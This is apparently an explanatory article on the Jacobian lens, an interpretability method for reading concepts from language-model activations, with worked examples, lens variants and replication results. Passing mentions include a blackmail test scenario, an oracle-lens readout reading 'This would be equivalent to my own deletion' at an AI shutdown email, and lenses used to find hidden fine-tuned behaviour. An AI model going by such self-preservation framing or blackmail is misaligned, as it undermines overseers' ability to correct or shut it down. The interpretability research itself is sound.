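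If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens. Each later layer adds an update to the state, so a small change to the state reaches the final layer intact, along with any changes it causes in those updates. The logit lens keeps only the original change and omits the changes in the updates and every effect on later positions. In *JLence*, an independent reimplementation tested on four open models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity gave exactly the same scores as the logit lens.

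*J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, compares the two lenses on Google's Gemma 3 4B, a small model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the logit lens gave possible next words such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The J-lens gave "Spiders" by layer 21 and ranked it first from layer 22 to layer 24, then shifted to "legs" and "claws". "Spiders" is a poor next word for this prompt, but a sensible continuation depends on the idea.

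### An example with two words

A made-up example shows how later positions change the ranking. Suppose a state comes from a position in a text about an orchard, where the next word is "of" and there are three later positions. The state has only two entries, 1 for "of" and 0.8 for "fruit", and neither word affects the other's score.

| | "of" | "fruit" |
|---|---|---|
| Amount in the state | 1 | 0.8 |
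| Effect at the current position | 1 | 0.1 |
| Effect at each of three later positions | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average effect over the four positions | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| **Logit lens score** | 1 | 0.8 |
| **Score from the current position only** | 1 | 0.08 |
| **J-lens score** | 0.25 | 0.32 |

The average effect of "fruit" is $(0.1 + 3 \times 0.5)/4 = 0.4$, and multiplying by the 0.8 in the state gives 0.32. The softmax and the rescaling don't change the order, so the table leaves them out.

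The logit lens ranks "of" first because the state contains slightly more of it. A lens that measures only the effect on the current position favours "of" even more strongly, since later layers mostly keep "fruit" from influencing the next token. The J-lens ranks "fruit" first because the influence of "fruit" is spread over the rest of the text. All three lenses read the same state, so their rankings differ only because they count different effects.

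### How the method weights positions

The formula averages over pairs of positions, but the Anthropic team's published pseudocode adds up each source position's effects on all target positions. It then averages these sums over source positions, and finally over prompts. In the example, adding gives scores of 1 and 1.28 instead of 0.25 and 0.32. Both are four times larger, so their order stays the same. With prompts of equal length, the two versions of the real lens also differ only by a constant factor, which the rescaling step removes.

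Every pair of positions therefore counts equally, and most pairs join a position to a later one. The default lens uses sequences of 128 tokens, which contain 8,256 pairs. Only 128 of these (about 1.6 percent) pair a position with itself. For a sequence of $S$ tokens, the share is $2/(S+1)$. *JLence* obtained exactly this number when it computed the average for the last layer, where a state can affect only its own position.

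The current position contributes more than 1.6 percent of the lens. A change to a state reaches the final layer at its own position intact, but it can reach later positions only through attention, and its effect on each of them is usually much smaller. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, an individual researcher's notes on a set of published lenses, reports that the part that arrives intact dominates the matrix. Lens directions from an untrained model had a cosine similarity of 0.509 with those from the trained one (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). After the researcher subtracted the part that arrives intact, the similarity fell to 0.008.

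The J-lens is thus a logit lens with a correction that includes many small effects on later text. Together, these effects can be large enough to determine which word scores highest. A token in the middle of a 128-token sequence has 64 later positions. If "fruit" had an effect of only 0.02 at each of them, its summed score would be $0.8 \times (0.1 + 64 \times 0.02) = 1.10$, still higher than the score of 1 for "of".

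Two further choices differ from the plain formula. In Sonnet 4.5, the default lens measures effects on the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier. The team suspects the last layer mostly fine-tunes next-token probabilities. According to the Olmo notes, the reference code also leaves out the first few source positions and the last one, which has no later positions to affect.

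The lens does not need many prompts. The Anthropic team found that a lens averaged over 10 prompts beat the logit lens and the tuned lens, and that more prompts brought modest gains. For Olmo 3 7B, two lenses built from different sets of 25 documents had a cosine similarity of 0.987 after the same subtraction.

### Why the method averages over prompts

A Jacobian from a single prompt would be more accurate for that prompt, but it would mix a concept's general tendency to make the model say the corresponding word with whatever the model is doing with the concept in that text. In the riddle about the animal that spins webs, a stronger representation of "spider" in the state makes the answer "8" more likely, so a single-prompt Jacobian would translate "spider" into "8", much as the tuned lens tends to.

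Averaging over prompts mostly removes effects that occur in only a few of them. Suppose that in each of 1,000 prompts, a unit of "spider" raises the score of "spider" itself by 0.05. In the 10 prompts that ask about numbers of legs, it also raises the score of "8" by 1, and in the other 990 it has no effect on "8". The average increase is then 0.05 for "spider" and 0.01 for "8", even though "8" gets the larger increase in the leg prompts.

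The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache regard this step as the core of the method. In their contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), they say that it separates what the model is ready to report from what only affects the output in one context. The model could say a word it is ready to report if someone asked, even if it never actually says it.

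Averaging only imperfectly separates a concept's name from its uses. An effect that recurs in most contexts remains after averaging, even if it reflects a use of the concept rather than its name. For example, a concept for "Los" would probably make "Angeles" more likely in nearly every context. If a concept makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely in the other half, the effects cancel and the word never shows up.

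### Lens vectors and the J-space

Multiplying the unembedding by the averaged Jacobian gives a matrix $W_U J_\ell$ with one row per vocabulary token. Each row is that token's lens vector, written $v_y$ for token $y$. It is a direction in the residual stream at layer $\ell$, and up to the rescaling, a token's score is the inner product of its lens vector with the state:

$$\text{score}(y) \approx \langle v_y, h_\ell \rangle$$

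In the orchard example, the lens vectors are $(0.25, 0)$ for "of" and $(0, 0.4)$ for "fruit". A researcher interested in one word can compute its score alone. They can also change the state by adding a multiple of the word's lens vector, $v_y$, to it.

A ranked list is a poor guide to what a state contains, because similar words have similar lens vectors. Suppose the lens vectors are $(1, 0)$ for "dog", $(0.95, -0.3)$ for "dogs" and $(0, 1)$ for "park", and the state is $(1, 0.5)$, which is one part "dog" and half a part "park". The scores are 1 for "dog", 0.8 for "dogs" and 0.5 for "park", so "dogs" ranks above "park" even though the state has no separate "dogs" component.

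Sparse decomposition deals with this by finding a small set of lens vectors that, added in nonnegative amounts, come close to the state. The Anthropic team uses gradient pursuit, an algorithm that adds one vector at a time and readjusts the amounts after each addition. In the example, it would pick "dog" first, leaving $(0, 0.5)$. Adding "dogs" wouldn't bring the sum any closer to the state, so it would pick "park" next.

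The J-space is the set of vectors that one can build by adding together at most $k$ lens vectors, with no negative amounts. The limit is essential because a model has far more tokens than entries per state, so with enough lens vectors one can usually build any state, in many different ways. Geometrically, the J-space is a large collection of cones, one for each choice of $k$ tokens. It isn't a linear subspace, since the sum of two vectors in it may need more than $k$ lens vectors, and the model doesn't keep it separate from the rest of the residual stream.

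*J-Space* usually sets $k$ to 25 or less. This limit comes from adding lens vectors to the reconstruction of a state until the next one improves the reconstruction less than a random direction of the same size would. In the middle layers, the median number of vectors levelled off at around 25. Several tokens can express the same idea, so 25 tokens can represent fewer than 25 ideas.

Together, the active lens vectors account for little of the variance among states. Their share varied by layer but never exceeded 10 percent. The team also recorded the state just before Sonnet 4.5 answered "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. The remainder should represent that one concept, but the 16 best-fitting lens vectors captured a median of only 6 to 7 percent of it.

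More than 90 percent of the variation in the state lies outside the J-space, which limits what anyone can conclude from a J-lens readout about the state as a whole. The rest presumably includes grammar, bookkeeping about the text, and details of concepts that no single token expresses. Variance doesn't measure importance, though, and a small component can have large effects.

The vocabulary is an awkward set of labels for concepts. Also in the commentary, Patrick Butlin and three other AI consciousness researchers point out that "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" can each have a lens vector. A model might also distinguish a dog that acts from one that is acted on, but no token marks that difference. Words that span several tokens remain a problem too. In a test scenario involving blackmail, the J-lens readout contained only the fragments "black" and "ext".

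The Anthropic team tried to fix this with a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words, including some with several tokens. For each word, Claude wrote passages that led up to it, and the team averaged the states just before the word would appear. The template lens found "blackmail" in the same state. But its vectors come from contexts where the model is about to say the word. Like the tuned lens, it also sometimes showed the final answer too early instead of the intermediate step.

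### Why effects on later tokens should reveal concepts

In his part of the commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, offers an explanation for why derivatives of the output should pick out concepts in the middle of a network. His explanation builds on earlier research into how models recall facts.

His example is "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which a model completes with "basketball". At the token "Jordan", the model combines the current token with the previous one, "Michael". The feed-forward networks work like a database and add stored facts about the person, including "basketball" and "Chicago". At "of", once it is clear that the next word should be a sport, attention retrieves "basketball" from the earlier position.

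At "Jordan", the model can't yet determine which fact it will need. "Basketball" is very unlikely to be the next token, so information about it does little to improve the prediction at that position. If Nanda's account is right, this is an example of pre-caching. A small increase in "basketball" at "Jordan" raises the score of "basketball" at "of", four tokens later. The Jacobian between the two positions captures this effect, but a readout of the next token need not.

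The example also shows why the method's long horizon doesn't imply that the model forecasts far ahead. The state at "Jordan" would be exactly the same if the sentence continued "was born in", because later tokens can't affect it. So although "basketball" appears five tokens after "Jordan" in this sentence, the information isn't tied to that or any other position, which makes it concept content rather than later-token content.

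Nanda explains why we should expect one averaged matrix to find such concepts in many different texts. Many parts of a model can produce the concept of basketball and many others can use it, so it is efficient for them to share one direction, much as programmers give a piece of code one clear interface. If only one part uses another's output, the two could share a format that no other part uses, and the lens would probably miss it.

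Nanda is less sure why the shared direction should be related to the *word* "basketball". One reason he gives is that saying the word is a common thing for a model to do with a concept. He also suggests that training may have favored this direction. Any direction would work as long as every part of the model uses the same one, and many different texts could reinforce the direction tied to the output word, while other influences cancel out. This guess is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. Nanda finds it surprising that the logit lens works in the middle layers at all, and he expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and to show others that aren't there.

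### Jacobians and regression

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens are both linear maps from a middle layer to the output, yet they give very different words. Nanda's explanation is that the tuned lens is a regression and the Jacobian is a derivative. The regression finds what the final state usually looks like when a middle state contains "basketball", including everything that later layers tend to work out from it. The derivative measures how the output changes when "basketball" increases slightly in a typical text. Such a small increase doesn't start computations that were not already running, so the readout stays closer to what the middle state already contains.

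Nanda slightly overstates this when he says that the model "just reports the contents of the activations without any further processing". The derivative passes through all the later layers and includes the effect of the change on any computation already running there. Averaging over prompts helps keep such effects out of the list as much as the small size of the change does.

The lenses behave roughly as Nanda's explanation implies. On a prompt where Sonnet 4.5 must think of Mars to answer "red", the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively deeper layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 percent of the way through the network onwards. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but gave fragments such as "vah" below 58 percent.

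The Anthropic team also found that in roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix barely differs from the identity. The tuned lens predicts better than the logit lens there almost entirely because of the constant vector $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. Without this vector, the two lenses gave nearly identical readouts. A lens can therefore improve its predictions by learning what usually comes next, without decoding anything more from the state. The J-lens has no constant vector and is not optimized for prediction accuracy.

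The team then compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the input nor the predicted output, and the researchers checked whether that concept reached the top of the readout at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions and word associations, but large on multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and recognizing misspelled words. The tuned lens did worst overall and found almost none of the concepts in word associations and poetry, where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

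### A disposition is not a forecast

The matrix $J_\ell$ is the same for every text, so it captures the average effect of "fruit" on later tokens, not its effect in a particular text. A high J-lens score for "fruit" therefore doesn't mean that "fruit" is coming, and the J-lens is not a long-range version of Future Lens. In the orchard example, the score would still be 0.32 even if later layers didn't use "fruit" at all in this text and its actual effect at all three later positions were zero.

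The lens also predicts the next token poorly. The Anthropic team measured the KL divergence between each lens's readout and the model's real next-token distribution, and through most of the network the J-lens was further off than even the logit lens. *JLence* instead measured how often a lens's top-ranked word was also the model's top next token. In layers 19 to 26 of the 42 layers in Gemma-2-9b, the J-lens matched at 11 to 14 percent of positions and the logit lens at 6 to 8 percent. The two results are compatible, because the models differ and KL divergence depends on the whole distribution rather than the top word. But the J-lens isn't always the worst of the lenses at predicting the next token. In Gemma its top word still differed from the model's at more than 85 percent of positions, though that word could be a later token, a concept or noise.

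A better test uses text whose continuation is already known. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. At the "ook" in "crookedly", the J-lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers, with "lemon" sometimes near the top. In the last few layers, the list changed to "edly", the rest of the word. No fruit appears in the sentence, so "orange" wasn't a prediction of the text the model was copying.

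The experiment is weaker evidence about whether the model was deliberately concentrating on fruit. Across many such trials, the target concept almost never appeared when the prompt didn't mention it, but naming it without any instruction to think about it worked nearly as well as the instruction did. With either prompt, the readout contained a concept that didn't belong in the sentence.

Injecting a concept shows more directly that the model says a word it is disposed to say only when the context calls for it. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 that they might plant a thought in its activations and asked whether it noticed one. They added the lens vector for "lightning" to the state at every token of the user's message. The model reported lightning at the point in its answer where it had to name the thought, and did not say the word before that. If lens vectors simply forced their words into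 the text, "lightning" should also have appeared earlier in the answer. With 100 different concepts, the model named the right one in most trials.

Other results from the same paper are harder to interpret. The team gave the model a passage that called for an adjective as its next word. When asked for the next word, the model correctly gave an adjective ("unacceptable"), but "adjective" never reached the top ten of the J-lens at any position in the passage. When the team asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" or a related word appeared at three positions. This fits the idea that the lens finds what the model is ready to put into words, since the model must have used the part of speech in both cases. But "adjective" was also the answer the model was about to give to the second question, so its appearance could equally be an early version of that answer, which would make it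 later-token content.

Some evidence suggests that the balance between upcoming text and concepts varies by position. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the Anthropic team trained a separate model, the "oracle lens", to describe a state in short phrases instead of single tokens. At most positions the phrases read like continuations of the text. After "for k" in code, for example, the phrase was the rest of the loop. At full stops, line breaks and the ends of messages, the phrases often read like comments on the situation. In an email announcing an AI system's shutdown, the phrase at the timestamp was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion", while the model's actual continuations were along the lines of "2 hours ago". The oracle lens learned from template vectors, which come from states just before a word, so it may lean towards upcoming text more than the J-lens does.

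The J-lens doesn't show how far ahead a word's effects occur, because it adds up the effects on all later positions. In the orchard example, "fruit" had an effect of 0.5 at each of three later positions. If it had an effect of 1.5 at one of them and none at the other two, the average would still be 0.4 and the score 0.32. One would expect the first pattern from a topic and the second from a word with a fixed place in the sentence. To tell how much of a word's score comes from the next token and how much from later ones, one has to compute the lens separately for the current position and for the positions after it.

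## What happens when the lens is restricted to the next token

The J-lens matrix mixes two kinds of effect, which can also be computed separately. One is the effect of a state on the output at its own position, which is the prediction of the next token. The other is its effect on the outputs at all later positions. For sequences of $S$ tokens, the full matrix is

$$J_\ell = \frac{2}{S+1}\,J_\ell^{\text{self}} + \frac{S-1}{S+1}\,J_\ell^{\text{future}}$$

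The Anthropic team built a "self-only" lens from the first part and a "future-only" lens from the second. In the orchard example, the self-only lens gives "of" a score of 1 and "fruit" a score of 0.08. The future-only lens gives them 0 and 0.4.

If J-lens readouts are just early candidates for the next token, the self-only lens should do about as well as the full one. If the full lens finds concepts because it counts effects on later tokens, the self-only lens should lose most of that advantage.

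A good score for the self-only lens would not prove that its words are about the next token, because the restriction applies only to the effects that go into the matrix. Suppose that in an average text, adding "Mars" to a state makes the model slightly more likely to output "Mars" immediately. The self-only lens then has a usable direction for "Mars", and it can find the concept even in a state where the next token is "red". The comparison therefore tests whether a lens needs later effects to find concepts, and it gives only indirect evidence of how far ahead those concepts refer.

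### Scores in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team scored the variants on the same six sets of prompts it had used to compare the J-lens with the logit and tuned lenses: two-step questions, arithmetic, multilingual prompts, poetry, misspelled words and word associations. An intermediate concept, always a single-token word, counts as found if it is among the lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer, at one chosen position in the prompt. Pass@k is the share of concepts found. The overall score is the area under the curve of pass@k against the logarithm of $k$, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1.

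According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the lens variants scored fairly similarly. Measuring effects on the second-to-last layer and taking a plain average found slightly more concepts than the alternatives. Another variant froze attention, so a small change to a state could affect what attention passes on but not which positions it draws from. This sometimes produced lens vectors with a stronger effect on the model's output. Leaving out the first few tokens of each text, or the positions just before punctuation, made no meaningful difference.

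In his commentary on the paper, Neel Nanda describes the same comparison differently. He writes that lenses restricted to a single token only mildly outperform the logit lens, and that counting later tokens explains the rest of the J-lens's advantage. On this reading, the J-lens finds more concepts than the logit lens mainly because it takes later tokens into account.

The two descriptions are hard to reconcile. The full J-lens beat the logit lens by a wide margin on four of the six tasks, so a self-only lens can't be close to both of them there. Both descriptions might still be true as rough summaries across all the tasks. Nanda's is more specific about the self-only lens, but "mildly" is imprecise, and this is one comparison in one model.

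Nanda also reports that, in the experience of the researchers behind the paper, even the single-token version gives better readouts than the logit lens in earlier layers, around the late middle of the network. The scores would largely miss this because a concept counts as found if it appears at any layer. For example, if the single-token version shows "Mars" from 45 percent of the way through the network and the logit lens shows it only from 65 percent, both get full marks as long as each eventually ranks it first.

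The J-lens therefore seems to improve on the logit lens in two ways. It corrects for the drift in coordinates between layers, which helps even when the lens counts only effects on the next token, and it also counts effects on later text. The pass@k scores are more sensitive to the second improvement than to the first.

### The same split in Qwen3-8B

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, ran a similar comparison on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, where they work. They used the same six kinds of task and built each lens from the same 200 passages of Wikipedia text. Their concept score counts every combination of layer and position at which an intermediate concept is in the top 10. Unlike with the Anthropic team's measure, a lens scores higher if it shows the concept at many layers.

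| Task | Full lens | Next token only | Later tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word associations | 4.70 | 4.72 | 4.20 |
| Two-step questions | 16.58 | 13.28 | 16.75 |
| Multilingual prompts | 40.07 | 33.61 | 30.44 |
| Order of operations | 12.82 | 12.75 | 6.24 |
| Poetry | 19.54 | 18.84 | 16.91 |
| Misspelled words | 14.40 | 16.11 | 10.78 |
| **Reported average** | 18.71 | 17.07 | 15.02 |

The next-token lens kept 91 percent of the full lens's average score. Effects on later tokens clearly mattered for two-step questions and multilingual prompts, where removing them lowered the score by 20 and 16 percent respectively. On misspelled words, removing them raised the score.

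This doesn't necessarily contradict Nanda, because Yan and colleagues did not test the logit lens. If the logit lens had scored 16, later effects would account for 1.64 points of the full lens's 2.71-point lead over it, or about 60 percent, but if it had scored 5, they would account for only 12 percent. The results still show that in this model a lens can find most of these concepts without using any effects on later text.

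The lens built only from effects at later positions kept 80 percent of the concept score. It contains only effects that travel through attention, so it lacks the part that arrives intact and dominates the full matrix. Attention must therefore often carry concepts to later positions in a form that the unembedding can turn into the right word, as we would expect if many parts of the model share the same directions.

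Yan and colleagues also counted how many consecutive layers, working back from the output, ranked the actual next token first. The average was 0.94 layers for the full lens, 1.00 for the next-token lens and 0.63 for the later-tokens lens. They had hoped that removing the effects on the current position would leave a lens that showed only concepts, but the lens became worse at showing both concepts and the next token. The direction that makes the model say a word now evidently overlaps with the one that makes it say that word later, so splitting the matrix can't cleanly separate drafts from concepts in the readout.

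#### Keeping only the largest effects

Most pairs of positions contribute little to the matrix. Yan and colleagues measured each pair's contribution by the squared size of its Jacobian. Some of the large values were at or near the current position, and the rest belonged to a few special positions that influence much of the later text or draw on much of the earlier text.

Using only the largest 20 percent of pairs raised the average concept score from 18.71 to 22.14, with gains on every task except two-step questions. Using only the largest 1 percent lowered the score to 16.45. So the plain average seems to include a good deal of noise, but the best lens still needs many more pairs than the top 1 percent. Yan and colleagues describe the work as unfinished and tested the filter on only one model.

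### Two theories of the average

Yan and colleagues also propose that the J-lens is a kind of forecast. They consider a function $f$ that takes a middle-layer state and gives the average final state at the current and later positions. If middle-layer states followed a normal distribution, the average derivative of $f$ would equal the slope of the best linear prediction:

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

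The right-hand side is the formula for a linear regression. If the equation held, the J-lens would give the best linear prediction of the upcoming text, and Nanda's distinction between derivatives and regressions would no longer apply.

The assumption fits transformers poorly. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out that a few entries in a transformer's states can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. A second problem is that the final states also depend on all the other tokens in the text, so a regression on one state picks up whatever tends to accompany it. Yan and colleagues' own error estimates are largest in early layers and shrink towards the output. The forecast interpretation is therefore most accurate near the end of the network, where every lens converges on the next token anyway.

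Ostrow and colleagues offer a different account, in which averaging over positions favours content whose effects change slowly. For a direction $v$ in the residual stream, they split the strength of the lens's response into three factors:

$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the direction's effect on later positions. The factors $\rho_\tau$ and $\rho_c$ range from 0 to 1 and measure how consistent the effect is across positions and across texts, respectively. Suppose one direction raises a word's score by 0.5 at each of the next four positions, while another alternately raises and lowers it by 0.5. The effects are equally large, but the first averages 0.5 and the second averages zero.

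The experiment used small two-layer transformers trained on artificial sequences. The sequences had three hidden variables, each with a position on a ring of eight places. One stayed put apart from random jumps, one moved a quarter turn per token, and one moved half a turn per token. The theory predicts that the J-lens will respond most strongly to the stationary variable and least to the fastest. The responses followed this order in every training run at the first layer, and in all but one at the second.

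If this carries over to language models, topics and standing instructions should be more prominent in the J-lens than grammar, which changes from word to word. That would help explain why "orange" was prominent while Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting, and why "adjective" was missing when the model was merely about to write one. It would also mean that a word's prominence partly reflects how long its influence lasts, which is different from how far ahead the word will appear.

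Ostrow and colleagues also use their theory to propose a lens for faster-changing content. This "ω-J-lens" multiplies the effect at a distance of $\tau$ tokens by $e^{-i\omega\tau}$ before averaging. Setting $\omega = 0$ gives the ordinary average over later positions. At $\omega = \pi$, the sign alternates from one position to the next, so alternating effects add up and constant ones cancel. In the artificial task, different values of $\omega$ brought out variables that changed at different speeds. They suggest using such lenses to separate syntax from slower content, but they tested the idea only on toy models.

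### Replication in Qwen 3.6 27B

Nanda and two of his students, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tried to replicate the original results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 64 layers. They built their lens from 25 texts of 128 tokens each, mostly from the Pile. They measured effects on the second-to-last layer and skipped the first four tokens, whose states were unusually large.

The small sample is probably not a serious weakness, because the Anthropic team gained little from using more than 10 texts. Nanda calls even the results from a single text "pretty respectable". Other researchers have used sample sizes in between, such as the 300 passages in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which uses lenses to look for hidden behaviour that fine-tuning has added to a model.

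The group had to write new prompts to suit the model's abilities. They scored each lens by the harmonic mean of the intermediate concept's rank:

$$\text{score} = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/\text{rank}_i}$$

Lower scores are better. Ranks of 1, 10 and 1,000 give a score of about 2.7, compared with an ordinary mean of 337, so one very bad rank has little effect. The baselines were the logit lens on the English word for the concept, and the J-lens on the word's Chinese translation and on the final answer.

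| Task | Outcome, as the group judged it |
|---|---|
| Multilingual prompts | Replicated |
| Misspelled words | Replicated |
| Word associations | Replicated, despite poor scores |
| Two-step questions | Doubtful |
| Poetry | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

The group interprets the poor word-association scores generously, attributing them to prompts that accepted only one answer. It also reports that related words ranked much higher than unrelated ones. The group's explanation is reasonable, but it rests on reading individual examples. The group has doubts about the two-step questions because, in swap experiments, exchanging the answer worked better than exchanging the intermediate concept.

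In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens had a large lead over the logit lens on four tasks. Outside Claude, the results for multilingual prompts and misspelled words replicated, but those for poetry and arithmetic did not. Nanda suggests that experimenter error or a weaker model could explain the failures. A weaker model is perhaps the less likely explanation, because Yan and colleagues used their lens to find intermediate concepts in both tasks in the much smaller Qwen3-8B. But they used different prompts and a more lenient score, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

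The group also tried the lens on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a much larger model. Building the lens from four texts took about an hour on eight H200 GPUs, and it seemed to work reasonably well, although they did little checking.

### A test on GPT-2

An informal independent test compared the J-lens and the logit lens on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). It first measured the median rank each lens gave to the model's own top next token on 60 new prompts, where a lower rank is better. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. Its single win is doubtful, since the reported ranks at that layer are 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens.

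This result is consistent with the original paper, where the J-lens was also worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token but better at finding intermediate concepts.

The second measure used the tokens one to five places ahead, which should suit a lens that counts later effects. The J-lens reportedly did worse again at every distance. In the small model, the write-up reports the logit lens's value minus the J-lens's as about −8 to −9 nats (a nat is a unit of log-probability), but it doesn't define the value. It is probably a loss, where lower is better, because the write-up describes the J-lens as worse throughout. If it is a log-probability, the same numbers mean that the J-lens did better.

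In the medium model, the gaps were −4.97, −6.75, −7.24, −7.18 and −7.28. All five are smaller than those in the small model, although the write-up concludes that the J-lens falls further behind in larger models. The difference between the gap for the nearest token and the gaps for more distant ones did grow.

#### Why the J-lens did so badly

If the small model's gaps are differences in loss, they are large enough to suggest a faulty readout. A lens that gave all of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens the same probability would have a loss of $\ln(50{,}257)$, or 10.8 nats. GPT-2 small's own next-token loss on ordinary text is around 3 nats, and a logit-lens readout of tokens further ahead should do worse. Adding the 8-nat gap puts the J-lens's loss above 11 nats, which is worse than giving every token the same probability.

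The first positions of each text are a more likely cause than having too few texts to fit the lens, because increasing the number of texts from 30 to 150 changed little. Leaving out the first 16 positions improved the J-lens's typical rank in early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out the first 32 improved it to 408. A few unusual states had apparently distorted the average. The J-lens still performed worse after this correction, though by much less.

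GPT-2 is also an unfavourable model for this comparison. The logit lens works unusually well on it, so there is less coordinate drift to correct. GPT-2 also has less than a two-hundredth of the parameters of Qwen 3.6 27B and may not form many of the intermediate concepts that the six tasks test for. *JLence* found that the J-lens did better on a similar measure in the middle layers of Gemma-2-9b, so the GPT-2 result doesn't hold for every open model.

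#### Common tokens

The GPT-2 test is more useful for understanding scoring. GPT-2's output step adds a fixed amount to each token's score, whatever the text. Across a sample of 300,000 tokens, this amount correlated at 0.656 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Even a lens that decoded nothing would therefore rank commas and common words near the top, and it would often be right because those tokens occur so often.

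Subtracting the fixed amounts worsened the logit lens's median rank at the first layer from 43 to 910, so most of its apparent success there came from token frequency. The J-lens's median rank worsened from 2,759 to 40,992, far below the middle of the vocabulary. It stayed worse than the logit lens's at all 11 layers, so token frequency doesn't explain why the logit lens did better.

It does explain why the J-lens did better at 7 of the 11 layers when the tester kept only the largest 1 percent of the entries in its matrix. But across all 60 prompts, only nine different tokens ranked first, all of them filler such as commas and spaces.

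Newer models often lack this fixed term. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), which extends the J-lens to concepts longer than one token, gives the score of token $w$ in a model with a simpler form of normalization:

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{\langle v_w, h_\ell \rangle}{r}$$

Here $v_w$ is the token's lens vector, including the model's fixed rescaling of each entry, and $r$ is the same for every token. The formula doesn't add a constant to any token's score, but tokens with longer vectors get more extreme scores, so they reach the top of the list more easily. Nanda raises this as a possible reason why English words are so common in multilingual readouts.

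A component that all states share can also raise the same tokens in every list. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, had this problem when they adapted the J-lens to models that process images. Similar tokens topped the lists for different pictures, and the name of the object shown ranked below them. To correct this, they subtract the average state for a set of ordinary photographs before applying the lens, much as Tuomi subtracted one prompt's state from another's.

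Frequency is a smaller problem for the six concept tasks because they require a particular word, such as "Mars", that the prompt doesn't contain. This also makes them a better test of the J-lens than predicting the tokens that follow. But they don't measure horizon, because they don't account for where the word would appear in the text.

One could measure the horizon directly by recording how many tokens later each word in a set of readouts next appears, then doing the same for control words of equal frequency. If the readouts contain next tokens, their words would appear one token later more often than the control words do. If they contain later tokens, the excess would be at slightly longer distances. Concepts would show no sharp peak, and many would never appear.

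## Where in the network each kind of content appears

Every readout comes from one layer and one position, so a text of 100 tokens read at 25 layers gives 2,500 lists of tokens. Researchers lay these out as a map, with positions along one axis and layers along the other. The map gives a rough way to tell next-token predictions from longer-range content, because a prediction of the next token should change at almost every position, while a topic or an intermediate result can stay on the list for many positions in a row.

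### How to read a map

The viewer that Anthropic's researchers used for *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows the same readouts in several ways. A table prints only the top token in each cell, so it is quick to scan but leaves out every lower-ranked token. A heatmap shows the rank of a few tokens that the researcher has picked ("pinned"). It can reveal a word that never reaches the top, but only if the researcher thought to look for it. Other panels show one position at every layer, or one layer at every position.

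The team samples 25 evenly spaced layers and renumbers them from 0 to 100, so layer 38 is 38 percent of the way through the network. Because the sampled layers are about four points apart, a change that looks sudden on the map may be more gradual in the layers between them.

In the team's demonstration, the prompt asks Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply", and the model only counts to five. On the map, "halfway" and "done" follow the progress of the count, while "thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness" stay near the top of the lists. In the last few layers, the next token replaces all of them. The words about introspection may only echo the instruction. "Halfway" is better evidence of concept content, because it is in neither the prompt nor the answer and would be wrong as the next token anywhere in the count.

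### Silent tasks

The team uses the term "directed modulation" for an instruction changing what the model holds in its J-space. In the experiment where Sonnet 4.5 copies the sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, the lists at the "ook" in "crookedly" change with depth. The lists also change with depth in two related experiments, where the model evaluates 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, or silently counts the characters in each line of a text it is reading.

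| Silent task | Earlier readouts | Later readouts |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on citrus fruits | "fruit", "thinking", "imagine" | "orange", sometimes "lemon" |
| Evaluate 3² − 2 | "arithmetic", "math" | "nine", then "seven" |
| Count a line of 40 characters | "lines", "sentence", "length" | "forty", with "39", "41" and "fifty" |

In each case, words for the task appear in earlier layers than words for the result. In the two copying tasks, the last few layers then switch to the next token, "edly".

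The arithmetic case in the copying task separates results from predictions better than the sum that Opus 4.5 solved. In the readouts for that sum, 21 reached rank 1 around layer 71, 42 about eight points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Since 49 was both the result and the next token, its late appearance could reflect either one. In the copying task, the result is "seven" and the next token is "edly", and they appear at different depths.

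Neel Nanda, in his part of the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, finds the order of 21, 42 and 49 compelling. He adds that the steps may be less sharply divided than they look in the graph, because several layers probably lie between neighbouring points.

#### How often the target appears

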